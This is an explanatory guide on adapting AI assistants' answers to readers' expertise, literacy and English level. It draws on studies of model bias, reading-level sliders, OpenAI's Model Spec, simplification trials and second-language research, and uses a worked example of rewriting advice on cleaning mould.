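Some results were sensible. In nearly every occupation, E was higher when the user's stated job matched the question than when it came from another field. In all three models, it was also higher for adults than for children. But gender, race and income also shifted the scores, although none of them shows whether somebody can do a job. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users described as White or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The evidence on race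 and gender is weak, since the caption to the paper's main chart reports no significant differences for either.

The difficulty of the answers varied much less than the scores did. It hardly changed with race or gender but changed with income in all three models. Adding the user's occupation generally narrowed the gaps in difficulty between groups.

The same direction could affect decisions in a hiring task. The models judged 111 CVs for an IT job, and researchers again pushed them both ways along that direction.

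| Model | Hired when pushed towards "novice" | Hired with no push | Hired when pushed towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 95% | 99% |

The three models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones behind today's assistants, so the rankings of groups probably won't carry over. The method matters more for a developer, because a test that compares only the reading level of answers could show no difference between two groups of users even if the model represents them differently, and that difference might affect some other task. Later studies of answer quality have measured harm when a model takes a user to be poorly educated.

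### Why a website can't see a screen reader

An assistant on the web normally can't check whether someone is using a screen reader, so it can't rely on such a check to decide when to leave out tables. The browser builds a description of the page, with its headings, links and text, and hands it to the operating system, where the screen reader picks it up. Nothing in this process reports back to the website, and W3C's principles for designing web features advise against revealing that someone uses assistive technology. A site can try to guess from behaviour, such as moving through a page by keyboard, but plenty of sighted people do that too.

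Apple's and Google's phone systems let an installed app check whether the built-in screen reader is on, so an assistant's app could detect it even though the assistant's website can't.

Many blind users don't want websites to detect their screen readers. Detection would reveal a probable disability to every site they visit, including those of insurers and employers, and help advertisers track them. Some also remember separate "text-only" sites, which often lacked features and went out of date. But when an accessibility organisation surveyed screen-reader users in the 2010s, most said they would be comfortable with detection, especially if it improved access.

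Detecting a screen reader would also be less useful than it seems, because screen-reader users differ. Some navigate a properly coded table quickly and prefer it to a long list, while others are sighted. An app can serve all of them without detection by producing real headings, lists and tables for everyone and offering a "no tables" setting.

### Privacy law and inferred disability

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health data such as information about a disability. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. In that case, a partner's name in a public declaration could reveal someone's sexual orientation. A company that infers from a person's typing that they are dyslexic is therefore very probably handling health data, and usually needs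 their explicit consent. It may also have to give them a copy of the inference and let them correct it.

Some American states have similar rules. California treats the inferences a company draws to profile someone as personal information. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from non-health data.

A guess about a reader's health that shapes one answer and is then discarded may be legally debatable, but a stored note reading "probably has a visual impairment" is much harder to defend. A note reading "prefers lists to tables" is just as useful for the next answer and on its own reveals little about the reader's health. It is also more accurate, because the reader asked for the format and never confirmed the reason.

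### Letting the reader change the answer

A control for adjusting the answer lets readers correct the assistant's wrong guess about what they need without having to explain what was wrong. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) tested a slider with five positions, from the least to the most complex version of an answer. When the user moved it, the app highlighted the sentences that had changed substantially.

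Sixteen people, mostly academics in science and engineering, each chose two scientific topics they knew little about. They spent 15 minutes with the slider and 15 minutes with an otherwise similar chat without it. GPT-5 mini generated all the answers, with the five versions written for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher.

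Thirteen of the 16 participants valued the slider's flexibility. Thirteen also found the ordinary chat inconsistent, with too much or too little jargon or information. Seven typed the level they wanted into a follow-up message, and four of those had not yet seen the slider. However, ten wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six of those could hardly tell some neighbouring levels apart.

When making an answer simpler, all 16 participants wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. Panigrahi and August turned these wishes into measures and tried them on 98 questions written by scientists. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, information as the number of separate facts counted by GPT-4.1, and length as the number of characters. A set of five answers, ordered from simplest to most complex, passed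 on a measure only if the measure rose at every step.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three | Jargon, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% | 47% |

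The best model changed the amount of jargon in the right direction at every step for only 46% of the questions. The models could reliably lengthen an answer, but the longer version often had easier words or fewer facts. Sometimes the added text explained a difficult term plainly, which makes an answer easier.

The last column shows the results when Panigrahi and August replaced the academic audiences with a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. Every model did better on jargon with these levels, which were further apart. With the academic audiences, the models had trouble mostly with the more complex versions. Every model used more jargon in the second-simplest version than in the simplest for at least 88% of the questions, but GPT-5.1 increased jargon between the two most complex versions for only 28%. A larger test with 459 questions gave similar results.

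Passing all four steps is a demanding standard, because if the five versions differed only at random, jargon would rise at every step for about 1 question in 120. A score of 46% is therefore far above chance. A score of 51% would be close to chance only for a single step, though Panigrahi and August describe one such score as "close to chance level". All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

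The results favour three well-separated levels over five close ones. They also raise a doubt about using a single slider. A surveyor may want more jargon and a shorter answer, and a slider that changes jargon and length together can't provide that. Separate buttons for "shorter", "easier words" and "more detail" could. The simplest version must keep every warning, because a reader who chooses it may never see the other versions. The study didn't include people who read with difficulty, and its easiest academic level was for college students, so it can't show whether weaker readers would notice the slider, understand it or choose well with it.

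### OpenAI's guidance on using context

OpenAI's Model Spec now leaves style largely to the user's preferences, and a new section, "Consider context carefully", limits how a model may infer those preferences.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that people don't have to repeat themselves. But as Cornelißen reports, it should not use or mention a fact "merely because it is available". It has to weigh the benefit against the risk that the fact is out of date, misunderstood or seen by the wrong people. It should not turn a request made in one setting into a permanent preference unless the user wants that. It should also distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction of the same or higher standing.

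If a reader asks for a short answer while in a shop, that one request doesn't justify keeping all later answers short. If someone who once asked for no tables now asks for a table, the model should make one.

In a harder example from the Spec, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, a user has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because ordering the cake at once would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would give it too much weight. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives another example, in which someone who has confided a pregnancy asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. The equivalent mistake here would be to mention the writer's dyslexia in a report for a manager.

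Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples give little help with difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. Some difficult cases involve formatting. The Spec prefers the model to use context silently or naturally where it can. If the user asks how the model used that context, the model must answer fully and accurately, but a user who never suspects that their answers have been simplified has no reason to ask.

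### Inferring silently or asking

The argument for inferring a reader's needs without asking is that it requires no effort from the reader. Good teachers and doctors do this constantly, watching for a puzzled look and rephrasing without comment. Questions are hardest for the people that adaptation should help, since each one is more text to read and another reply to write. Being asked about one's reading can also hurt more than a slightly wrong answer.

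The case for asking readers what they need is that a wrong guess can go unnoticed. A teacher can see confusion on a pupil's face, but an assistant gets only the next message, if there is one. Readers who get an answer with facts left out won't notice the omission if they never knew those facts. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model then replaces the person's judgement with its own. If wrong guesses correlate with income or dialect, the same people will repeatedly get worse answers.

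Each argument is right about a different kind of change. Moving the answer to the top, choosing a more common word or explaining a term delays a fluent reader by a few seconds at most, so the assistant can make these changes without comment, even with little evidence that the reader needs them. But if the assistant leaves out an option, a number or a reason, the reader can't tell that anything is missing. The assistant should therefore do this only if the reader asks, or should say what it left out and offer to add it.

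### A decision procedure

An assistant can go through these steps in order for each answer.

1. **Check for danger.** If someone may be at risk, begin with the action to take, in words almost anyone can follow. Don't ask about format.
2. **Look for a request.** Follow what the person asked for in this conversation, and otherwise their saved setting. The newest and most specific request wins.
3. **Check the channel.** Leave out anything it can't show or read aloud properly.
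4. **Read the question for knowledge of this topic.** Match the terms the person uses. Ignore spelling, dialect and name, and ignore their job unless the question falls within it.
5. **Decide whether to ask.** Ask one question, about the answer or the situation, if the possible answers differ a lot and a wrong guess would cost more than the delay. Give any part that is safe for everyone first.
6. **Otherwise, answer plainly.** Put the main point first, use familiar words and keep everything the person needs. If something optional is missing, offer it by name, as in "I can also explain why vinegar damages stone."
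7. **Adjust to the reaction.** If the person is confused or impatient, change the part that caused it and keep the change for the rest of the conversation. Save it for later conversations only if they want that, and record the format they chose, never a guess about why they need it.

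## Writing for readers with low literacy

About one in four adults in the OECD survey scored at literacy Level 1 or below. Most adults at this level can read a short answer from an assistant, but they read more slowly than fluent readers, and many skip parts or stop early. Writing for them therefore means thinking about which lines they will reach as well as which words they know.

### How people with weak reading skills read

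Fluent readers scan a page for what they need, but people with low literacy "plow" the text line by line, as Nielsen put it in *Lower-Literacy Users* (2005). They see little beyond the line they are on, lose their place when they scroll, and skip passages that look dense. They also tend to accept the first answer that seems good enough, because checking it would mean more reading.

Weak readers are more likely to try every word when a text seems very important, according to *What We Know About Users with Limited Literacy Skills*, a guide from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP). At other times they may start in the middle of a paragraph. ODPHP's *Reading and cognitive processing challenges online* includes an eye-tracking recording of a reader who read only the bulleted lists and skipped the dense paragraphs between them. In the original mould answer, the warning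 about toxic gas is in a separate paragraph below the steps, so that reader might have missed it.

Barnes, Kim and colleagues (2017) recorded the eye movements of 48 adults in a basic education programme in Florida as they read children's stories aloud. Their eyes moved forward about 2.4 characters at a time, compared with about six for skilled adults reading aloud. About 31% of their eye movements between words went backwards, compared with the usual 10–15%, though nerves about reading aloud may explain some of that. Uncommon words greatly slowed the least fluent readers. The backward movements were short, typically to about the third word back, which fits ODPHP's advice that weak readers rarely look back up a page for something they have read.

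Hard words may account for much of the slow reading among people with low literacy. In *Literacy skill and intra-individual variability in eye-fixation durations during reading* (2020), a study of 80 adults, those with lower literacy read more slowly on average. They had extremely long pauses more often, rather than spending longer on every word, and long words slowed them more than they slowed better readers.

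In a small trial in Philadelphia, Bass, Gordon and colleagues (*Using eye tracking and gaze pattern analysis*, 2016) showed 50 adults with limited literacy slides of emergency instructions for a "dirty bomb", an explosive that spreads radioactive material. Twenty-one saw the US government's text, written at a grade 8 reading level, and 29 saw a grade 5 version with pictures. On the slide about what to do indoors near the explosion, people spent an average of 32 seconds on the government's text and 17 seconds on the simpler version. Some people given the government's text read only a slide's title and first sentence. Others seemed to look away until enough time had passed to ask for the next slide.

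Among participants with the weakest reading, those who saw the simpler version rated their knowledge of what to do at 9.0 out of 10, compared with 6.7 in the other group. These ratings measure confidence. The simpler version also differed in several ways, so the trial can't separate the effect of the words from that of the pictures. But many guidelines recommend writing at a grade 8 level, and these readers struggled with it.

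### A writing procedure

These reading habits suggest six rules for an assistant's answer, most of which also follow from the plain-language standards.

1. Put the answer in the first sentence, and make sure that sentence is safe for someone who reads nothing else.
2. Recommend one option if it will work for most people. Keep the choice if it really belongs to the reader, as with medical treatment.
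3. Give each step one action and its own line, in the order the reader will do it.
4. Use common words, and the same word each time for the same thing.
5. Give amounts, sizes and times the reader can picture, and repeat them where the reader needs them.
6. Put each warning inside the step where the danger arises, before the reader can make the mistake.

The first rule affects the choice of cleaner as well as the wording. If the answer began "Use diluted bleach", a reader who stopped there would be told to use the most dangerous cleaner on the list without seeing a warning. Washing-up liquid is a better first recommendation, even if bleach would work faster on tiles.

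### The mould answer, rewritten

> Clean the mould with washing-up liquid and warm water.
>
> If the mould covers an area bigger than a bath towel, think about paying a professional to clean it.
>
> 1. Open a window or turn on the fan.
> 2. Put on rubber gloves, goggles and a mask.
> 3. Get an empty bucket. **Do not put bleach in it. Bleach can make a poisonous gas if you mix it with vinegar or any other cleaner.**
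> 4. Put a squirt of washing-up liquid in the bucket.
> 5. Fill half the bucket with warm water.
> 6. Scrub the mould with a stiff brush and the soapy water.
> 7. Rinse the wall with clean water.
> 8. Dry the wall with a towel.
>
> To keep mould away, turn on the fan after every shower and fix any leaks.
>
> If the mould does not come off, tell me if the wall is painted or tiled.

The answer no longer recommends bleach, but it keeps the bleach warning because many people have a bottle at home and might add some to the bucket to make the mixture stronger. The warning comes just before they mix anything and is now the only bold text. It no longer mentions ammonia, because few people know which products contain it and "any other cleaner" covers them all. It mentions vinegar because many people think of it as food, not as a cleaner.

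A bath towel is roughly one square metre, so the size limit hasn't changed. The answer still says "think about" paying a professional, because the original said "consider". A stricter version ("Do not clean it yourself") would be shorter and easier to follow, but it would turn a suggestion into a prohibition, and some people can't afford a professional.

The table is gone, along with its advice on vinegar, bleach and hydrogen peroxide. The last line lets the reader get that advice if they need it. If they reply that the wall is tiled and the mould is still there, the assistant can suggest bleach and repeat the warning. The word "diluted" is also a problem, because household bleach comes in different strengths and the right amount of water depends on the bottle. A ready-made mould spray needs no measuring.

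### Trials of simplified text

The largest trial of AI simplification comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used the company's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to rewrite 31 difficult passages in simpler language while keeping as much of the information as possible. The passages came from six subject areas and included medical research, contracts and tax advice. More than 4,500 people (4,563 in the paper's text, 4,813 in its tables) took part through an online survey platform and gave 49,582 answers to multiple-choice questions. They were randomly assigned to see the original, the simplified version or both, and to answer with or without being able to look back at the text.

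Among people who could look back at the text, those with the original got 44.3% of the questions right and those with the simplified version got 48.2%, a gain of about 4 percentage points. People who couldn't look back scored up to 9 points lower, but simplification helped them about as much. Each question had five options, so guessing would give a score of 20%.

Simplifying the text helped most with biomedical papers, where the gain was 14.6 points. The gain was 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Guidroz and colleagues report no clear gain for biology or for literature and philosophy, but in both subjects the simplified versions still made readers more confident in their answers.

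The trial's main limit here is that Google did not specifically recruit weak readers. It accepted only people whose native or main language was English. Only 3% of participants either had not finished high school or declined to give their education. People who answer online surveys for money also read on screens regularly, and the payment may have encouraged them to hurry.

In *The Readability Study*, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) tested the health literacy of 2,235 adults in Australia with four questions about a medicine label. The 28% who got more than one wrong were classed as having low health literacy. Participants then read about sciatica and knee arthritis in one of four versions, written at grade 8, 10, 12 or 14. The versions had the same key messages and differed mainly in word and sentence length. Average knowledge scores afterwards were between 8.9 and 9.1 out of 14 for all four.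 People with low health literacy scored about two points below those with high health literacy, and the easier versions did not measurably narrow the gap.

A rewrite can improve comprehension much more if it also reorganises and explains the content. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite a fictional Italian hospital letter with simpler words, a clearer order and explanations. Among 341 adults, the median score on five questions was 4 with the new letter and 2 with the old one. Among those with no background in healthcare, the medians were 3.5 and 1. The two letters scored about the same on an Italian readability index, so a developer who relied on that index would have missed the improvement.

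The study has weaknesses. Bert and colleagues assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even, and a quarter of them left before finishing the questions. The new letter also didn't help people find the date of their follow-up appointment. Its large effect may be partly because the original letter was full of hospital terminology, which left more room for improvement than the patient leaflets in the Australian trial. The original mould answer is somewhere between that letter and the leaflets, and its order and table probably do more harm than its long words.

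It is less clear whether weaker readers benefit more than others. Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, tested 192 adults in the US state of Georgia on the original consent form for a cancer trial and on a human-written plain-language version. The average score rose from 9.15 to 10.53 out of 15, and the gain did not depend on reading skill. However, the paper's scores for the form's four sections add up to only 9.69 for the plain version, so the gain may be smaller. About 15% of participants did worse with the plain version. By contrast, in an earlier trial by Leroy and colleagues, described in *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025), people with more education scored higher on the original health texts, but this link was weaker with simpler texts.

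Strong readers have little to gain from a simpler version of a text they already understand. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 803 people, more than 80% of them graduates, either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's simpler version. The average score was 5.61 out of 7 with the original and 5.78 with the simpler version.

Bass and colleagues recruited only weak readers for their trial of a text written by people. Similar trials of AI are hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Health Literacy* reviewed 18 studies, of which only five involved participants, and the largest of those had 109.

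### What simplification leaves out

The easiest way to simplify a text is to drop the parts that are hard to say simply, which are often qualifiers, exceptions, uncertainty and reasons, and sometimes whole facts. In Feinberg and colleagues' consent form, the original section on the purpose of the study lists what patients will need: a tumour biopsy, two scans and a blood sample. The plain version is half as long and mentions none of these, so someone could understand every word of it and not know that joining the trial means having a biopsy.

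AI rewrites also change meanings. Guidroz and colleagues print the three passages whose rewrites most improved people's answers, and two of those rewrites contain such errors. One original describes a lung disease as "increasingly recognized", which the model changed to "becoming more common", though doctors may simply be diagnosing it more often. The other original refers to a drug's "suppressive effect" on movement caused by alcohol in mice. The model wrote only that researchers tested how the drug "affected" that movement, which leaves out that the drug reduced it. Language models that summarise research also tend to turn findings about the people in a study into claims about people in general.

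Google had built a check for such losses. A second model split each original into separate claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, and gave penalty points: 4 for a false addition, 2 for a missing claim or a lost nuance, and 1 for a lost detail. Google divided the total by 10 and subtracted it from a readability score between 1 and 10. It used the result to choose the best instructions for the simplifier. A missing claim lowered the score by only 0.2, so a rewrite that gained one point for readability could lose four claims and still score higher overall. A missing warning counted the same as any other missing claim.

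A developer can use the same method with stricter rules. Before rewriting, the model lists the facts in the original and marks those that affect safety or a decision. Afterwards, it checks that each marked fact is still there and stated as strongly as before, and that the rewrite adds no claims. In *New Frontiers in Health Literacy*, Ayre, Mac and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the instruction "rewrite the text for people with low literacy" for 26 health texts. An instruction like this doesn't specify which facts the model must keep.

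Keeping a fact usually takes one more short sentence.

| What goes missing | Original | Too simple | Simple and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier | You can usually remove small patches yourself. | You can remove mould yourself. | You can usually clean off a small patch yourself. |
| Exception | Vinegar suits most tiles but damages natural stone. | Use vinegar on tiles. | You can use vinegar on most tiles. Do not use it on stone. It damages stone. |
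| Uncertainty | Hydrogen peroxide may lighten colours. | Hydrogen peroxide removes colour. | Hydrogen peroxide can make colours lighter. Try it on a small spot first. |
| Reason | Repair leaks, since mould regrows on damp walls. | Fix leaks. | Fix any leaks. Mould grows back if the wall stays wet. |

The complete versions are longer, so they take slow readers more time. An assistant can shorten them by including only what applies. If the person has said the wall is painted, the assistant can leave out the sentences about stone.

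Models also have trouble writing at the reading level they are asked for. In *Language models in digital psychiatry*, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to simplify healthcare information. The reading level of the output varied widely, and some of it strayed from the topic. Newer models may do better, and training for a target level may help, but a developer still needs to check the facts separately.

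### When text is the wrong medium

Even a short list of steps can be too much to read for adults below Level 1 in the OECD survey. It can help them to speak their questions and hear the answers. Nielsen notes that people with low literacy often have trouble spelling search terms, and a spoken question avoids that problem even if the reply is in writing.

Many weak readers also understand more when they listen. The adults in Barnes and colleagues' study scored at about a grade 4 level in reading comprehension and about a grade 7 level in listening comprehension. Their listening comprehension was still below average for adults, so reading a complicated answer aloud would solve only part of the problem. A spoken answer should use the same common words and give one step at a time, and the assistant should wait for the person to say "next" before going on.

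Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects, and someone who can't read the transcript can't see that the assistant misheard "peroxide" as "bleach". The assistant should repeat the important detail aloud ("You have bleach. Is that right?") before it gives instructions. Speaking is also less private than typing, so people may not want to ask about their health or debts on a bus.

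Pictures can support speech or a few written words. In Bass and colleagues' trial, recordings showed that people using the simpler slides followed the text and then looked at the photographs. But pictures can be ambiguous in ways that sentences aren't. Someone could think a drawing of a bleach bottle beside a vinegar bottle means to use both, especially if the cross over them is small, so the assistant should also say the warning aloud. A person who can't read a label can photograph the bottle with a phone and ask whether it contains bleach. If the photo is blurred, the assistant should ask for another one before it answers.

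There is less evidence for these designs than for simplified text, and it is older. Researchers working in India in the 2000s found that people who couldn't read failed at tasks with text menus but completed them with pictures and recorded speech. AI services for farmers in India and East Africa now answer spoken questions in local languages. These services tend to publish counts of users and questions, which don't show whether the farmers understood the answers. A better test would have people with low literacy either hear or read an answer, then compare how well each group used it, for example to choose the right bottle from a shelf.

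## Writing for readers using a second language

Someone with limited English can be highly educated. A surgeon who trained in Madrid may read English at CEFR level B1 and still know more about blood clots than almost any native speaker. That surgeon needs easier wording without simplified ideas, and following advice on writing for weak readers can make the wording harder.

A surgeon whose first language is Spanish will probably find "She should stop the anticoagulant five days before the operation" easier to read than "She should come off her blood thinner five days before the op." Spanish has *anticoagulante* and *operación*, while "come off" makes no sense word by word. Yet the first sentence has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 10.7, compared with 2.9 for the second, which uses short, everyday words.

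People who know a subject may gain less from simplified texts about it. In Crossley, Yang and McNamara's *What's so simple about simplified texts?* (2014), 48 Spanish-speaking students in Mexico read English news passages in original, intermediate and beginner versions. They answered 81% of true/false questions correctly after the beginner versions, 76% after the intermediate ones and 72% after the originals. Students who already knew more about the topics gained less from the easier versions, and seemed to understand the beginner versions slightly worse than other students did. Crossley and colleagues read this pattern off a chart and did not test it separately, so it is only tentative evidence. They suggest that knowledgeable readers think harder when a text leaves gaps for them to fill.

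### What makes English hard at each level

The CEFR describes what readers can do but doesn't list the features of English that they find difficult. The table below is a rough guide to those features, and a reader's first language can make any of them easier or harder.

| Level | What is often hard | Example | Easier wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Most words outside daily life, and sentences with several parts | "Before applying the cleaner, ventilate the room." | "Open a window. Then use the cleaner." |
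| A2 | Phrasal verbs, which combine a verb with a small word to make a new meaning | "Put off painting until the wall dries out." | "Wait until the wall is dry. Then paint it." |
| B1 | Idioms, strings of nouns, and links the reader has to work out | "Bathroom extractor fan failure is a red flag." | "If the fan in the bathroom does not work, the wall may get wet." |
| B2 | Rare words and less common idioms | "Mould is a telltale sign of damp." | "Mould often means that a wall is damp." |
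| C1 | Irony, cultural references and very rare words | "Painting over it is pure Potemkin village." | "Paint hides the mould but does not remove it." |

C2 readers need few changes that a native reader would not also want. Professional editors had simplified the news passages in Crossley and colleagues' study, rewording idioms for intermediate readers and removing idioms, phrasal verbs and passives for beginners. The beginner versions also repeated nouns from one sentence to the next far more often than the originals. An assistant can do the same by repeating "the wall" instead of switching to "the surface" or "it".

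European languages share many technical terms, such as "ventilation" and "condensation". These help less if the reader's first language is Chinese or Korean, although specialists who read English publications may know them anyway. Some words also look similar in two languages but mean different things. A Spanish speaker may think "constipated" means having a cold, because *constipado* does, so an assistant should add a brief explanation where such a mistake could matter.

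### Simplifying or elaborating

Researchers who study language teaching have long disagreed about how to make a text easier. A writer can simplify it by using shorter sentences and more common words, or elaborate it by keeping the difficult words and adding definitions, repetition and clearer links.

*Simplification or Elaboration?* (Ross, Long and Yano, 1991) illustrates the difference between simplifying and elaborating a text with the example of Paco, a student who falls asleep in class because he works at night to support his family. The simplified version has three short sentences and no "because", so the reader has to work out that Paco falls asleep because of his job. The elaborated version keeps everything in one sentence and adds "to earn money", which helps the reader guess what "support" means.

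Ross and colleagues gave 483 college students in Japan 13 English passages in one of three versions. The students had 70 minutes to answer 30 multiple-choice questions. The scores below are adjusted for small differences in the students' English. The last three rows cover only the 14 questions that most of the experts classified the same way.

| | Original | Simplified | Elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|
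| Total words | 1,563 | 1,614 | 2,458 |
| Words per sentence | 23.7 | 12.2 | 27.6 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 12.8 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| Overall score, out of 30 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| Finding a stated fact, out of 8 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Combining stated facts, out of 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Drawing a conclusion, out of 2 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Simplifying raised the overall score by about 4 percentage points, much the same as in Google's trial with native speakers. The elaborated version did not score clearly higher overall than the original or clearly lower than the simplified version, even though it was 50% longer than the simplified version and the readability formula rated it more than six grades harder. A developer who chose between these versions by reading level would have greatly overestimated the difference in scores.

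The last row, which supporters of elaboration cite, is based on two questions with four options each, so guessing alone would give an average score of 0.5. Students given the elaborated version scored highest, but only a little above that, and students given the other two versions did no better than guessing.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Effects of Elaboration Modification on Second Language Reading Comprehension*, a study of 507 ninth-graders in Korea, found that both methods improved comprehension. Students again did slightly better with the simplified texts, but the difference was not significant. Researchers also disagree about who benefits. In Crossley and colleagues' study, students with weaker English had particular trouble with the original texts, which suggests that they had the most to gain. But according to the same paper, Oh's *Two Types of Input Modification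 and EFL Reading Comprehension* (2001), a study of 180 Korean high-school students, found that simplifying helped the stronger readers and not the weaker ones.

Much of the case for elaboration is about teaching, since readers can't learn words that a writer has removed. Someone asking about a mouldy wall usually just wants to clean it, so this argument matters little unless they say they are practising English. The warning about short sentences matters more. Ross and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier studies and concluded that simplifying usually helps, but that short sentences alone may not, and sometimes make a text harder to follow.

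An assistant can both simplify and elaborate by leaving out what the reader doesn't need, keeping words such as "because" and "so", and explaining a difficult word only if the reader needs that word. Ross and colleagues similarly suggest elaborating a text first and then splitting any sentence that has become too long. A chat answer can be shorter than an elaborated textbook passage because the reader can ask what a word means.

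All of these experiments used students who read set passages and answered set questions, so the results are weak evidence of how well a 50-year-old builder would cope with an assistant's answer.

### The mould answer for a builder with B1 English

Suppose someone writes, "I am builder from Poland. How I remove mould from bathroom wall? Please easy English." The person has stated their trade, country and the kind of English they want, so the assistant doesn't need to guess.

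> Find out why the wall is wet before you clean it. If it stays wet, the mould will come back.
>
> 1. Check the pipes, the seal around the shower and the grout (*fuga*) for leaks.
> 2. If there is no leak, the cause is probably condensation. Check that the extractor fan works. Also check for a thermal bridge, because water condenses on the coldest part of the wall.
> 3. Before you clean, open a window or turn on the fan. Wear gloves, goggles and a mask.
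> 4. **Never mix bleach with vinegar, ammonia or any other cleaner. The mixture can produce toxic gas.** On tiles, use diluted bleach. Wait 10 minutes, scrub the tiles and rinse them.
> 5. On painted plaster, use washing-up liquid and water, because bleach does not work well on porous materials.
> 6. Dry the wall.
>
> If the mould has grown into plasterboard, replace that part of the board, because cleaning will not remove the mould.

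This answer has more technical content than the original. It deals with the cause of the damp, which a builder can fix, and drops the suggestion to hire a professional. "Condensation", "thermal bridge" and "porous" don't need definitions, because a builder knows the ideas and Polish has the similar words *kondensacja*, *mostek termiczny* and *porowaty*. Polish has no similar word for "grout", so the answer gives the Polish word after it. "Come back" and "turn on" are phrasal verbs, but common enough for most B1 readers.

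A native English speaker who reads with difficulty might find this version harder than the one in the previous section. The earlier version also had a different purpose, since it was for a householder who only wanted a clean wall.

### Keeping a conversation at a beginner's level

Asking a model for easy language does not reliably produce it. *Right at My Level* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rewrite Wikipedia text so that every word except names fell within a given vocabulary level. For English at A1, GPT-5.2 scored 45.1% on vocabulary coverage, which measures how well a text stays within that level. Results were generally worse in other languages. The task was hard, because the models also had to keep every part of the text, and few people could explain an encyclopedia article in A1 words.

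Conversation should be easier, since the model can choose what to talk about. In June 2025, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, compared four ways of keeping a chat partner's Japanese simple:

- **Basic prompt:** an instruction to speak at the learner's level, such as "absolute beginner".
- **Detailed prompt:** the same instruction with a description of the level, a sample conversation and 100 expressions the learner knows.
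- **Overgenerating:** the model writes five replies, and a program picks the one with the fewest difficult words.
- **FUDGE:** a small second model steers the main one while it writes.

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, works one piece of text at a time. The main model gives a score to each of the 50 likeliest next pieces. The second model, which has learned from Japanese sentences graded by difficulty, scores how likely each piece is to lead to a sentence at the right level. The program then combines the two sets of scores:

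ŷ = λa + (1 − λ)x

Here x is the main model's scores, a is the second model's scores, and λ sets how much weight difficulty gets. At λ = 0 the second model has no influence. Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.8 with learners, because the Japanese output became much less fluent above 0.9.

They also introduced a measure called the Token Miss Rate, where a token is a word or part of one:

Token Miss Rate = tokens above the learner's level ÷ all tokens in the reply

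Six learners at the University of Pennsylvania, most of them at about A1 or A2, had a short spoken conversation with each version and could also read the replies on a screen. After each reply they marked the words they didn't understand and said whether they had followed the overall meaning.

| Method | Replies understood | Token Miss Rate | Effort, out of 10 | Naturalness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
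| Basic prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Overgenerating | 58.3% | 12.1% | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Learners understood twice as many replies with FUDGE as with the basic prompt, with no obvious loss of naturalness. Replies produced with FUDGE also stayed easy, while those produced with the two prompts became harder as the conversation went on. Developers who rely on a prompt should therefore test replies from late in a conversation as well as early ones.

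The Token Miss Rate had a correlation of 0.78 with replies the learners could not follow, while a Japanese readability formula showed almost no relationship. However, in this part of the study Jin and colleagues calculated the rate from words the learners had marked. The correlation therefore shows that people who miss more words understand less, but not that a program with a word list can predict which words they will miss. The automatic version also counts any word not on its lists as understood.

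The sample was very small: six people, all studying Japanese at one university, who chatted about subjects such as hobbies. A method that steers a model towards easy words could stop it from using words like "bleach" or "toxic", so a developer who used the method for advice would have to make sure the model could still use words that matter for safety.

### Questions written in imperfect English

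Current models usually understand imperfect English, but the user may not understand the reply. For *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, Teng and Choo (2026) interviewed seven women who worked as carers in Singapore and watched them use a chatbot called Sophia. Four communicated well with it in short or broken English. One was pleased that when she wrote a few words, "it can reply a long long thing that is correct". Another had trouble with some of the English vocabulary in the replies. Three found it hard at first to write detailed messages in English and were more comfortable in their own languages.

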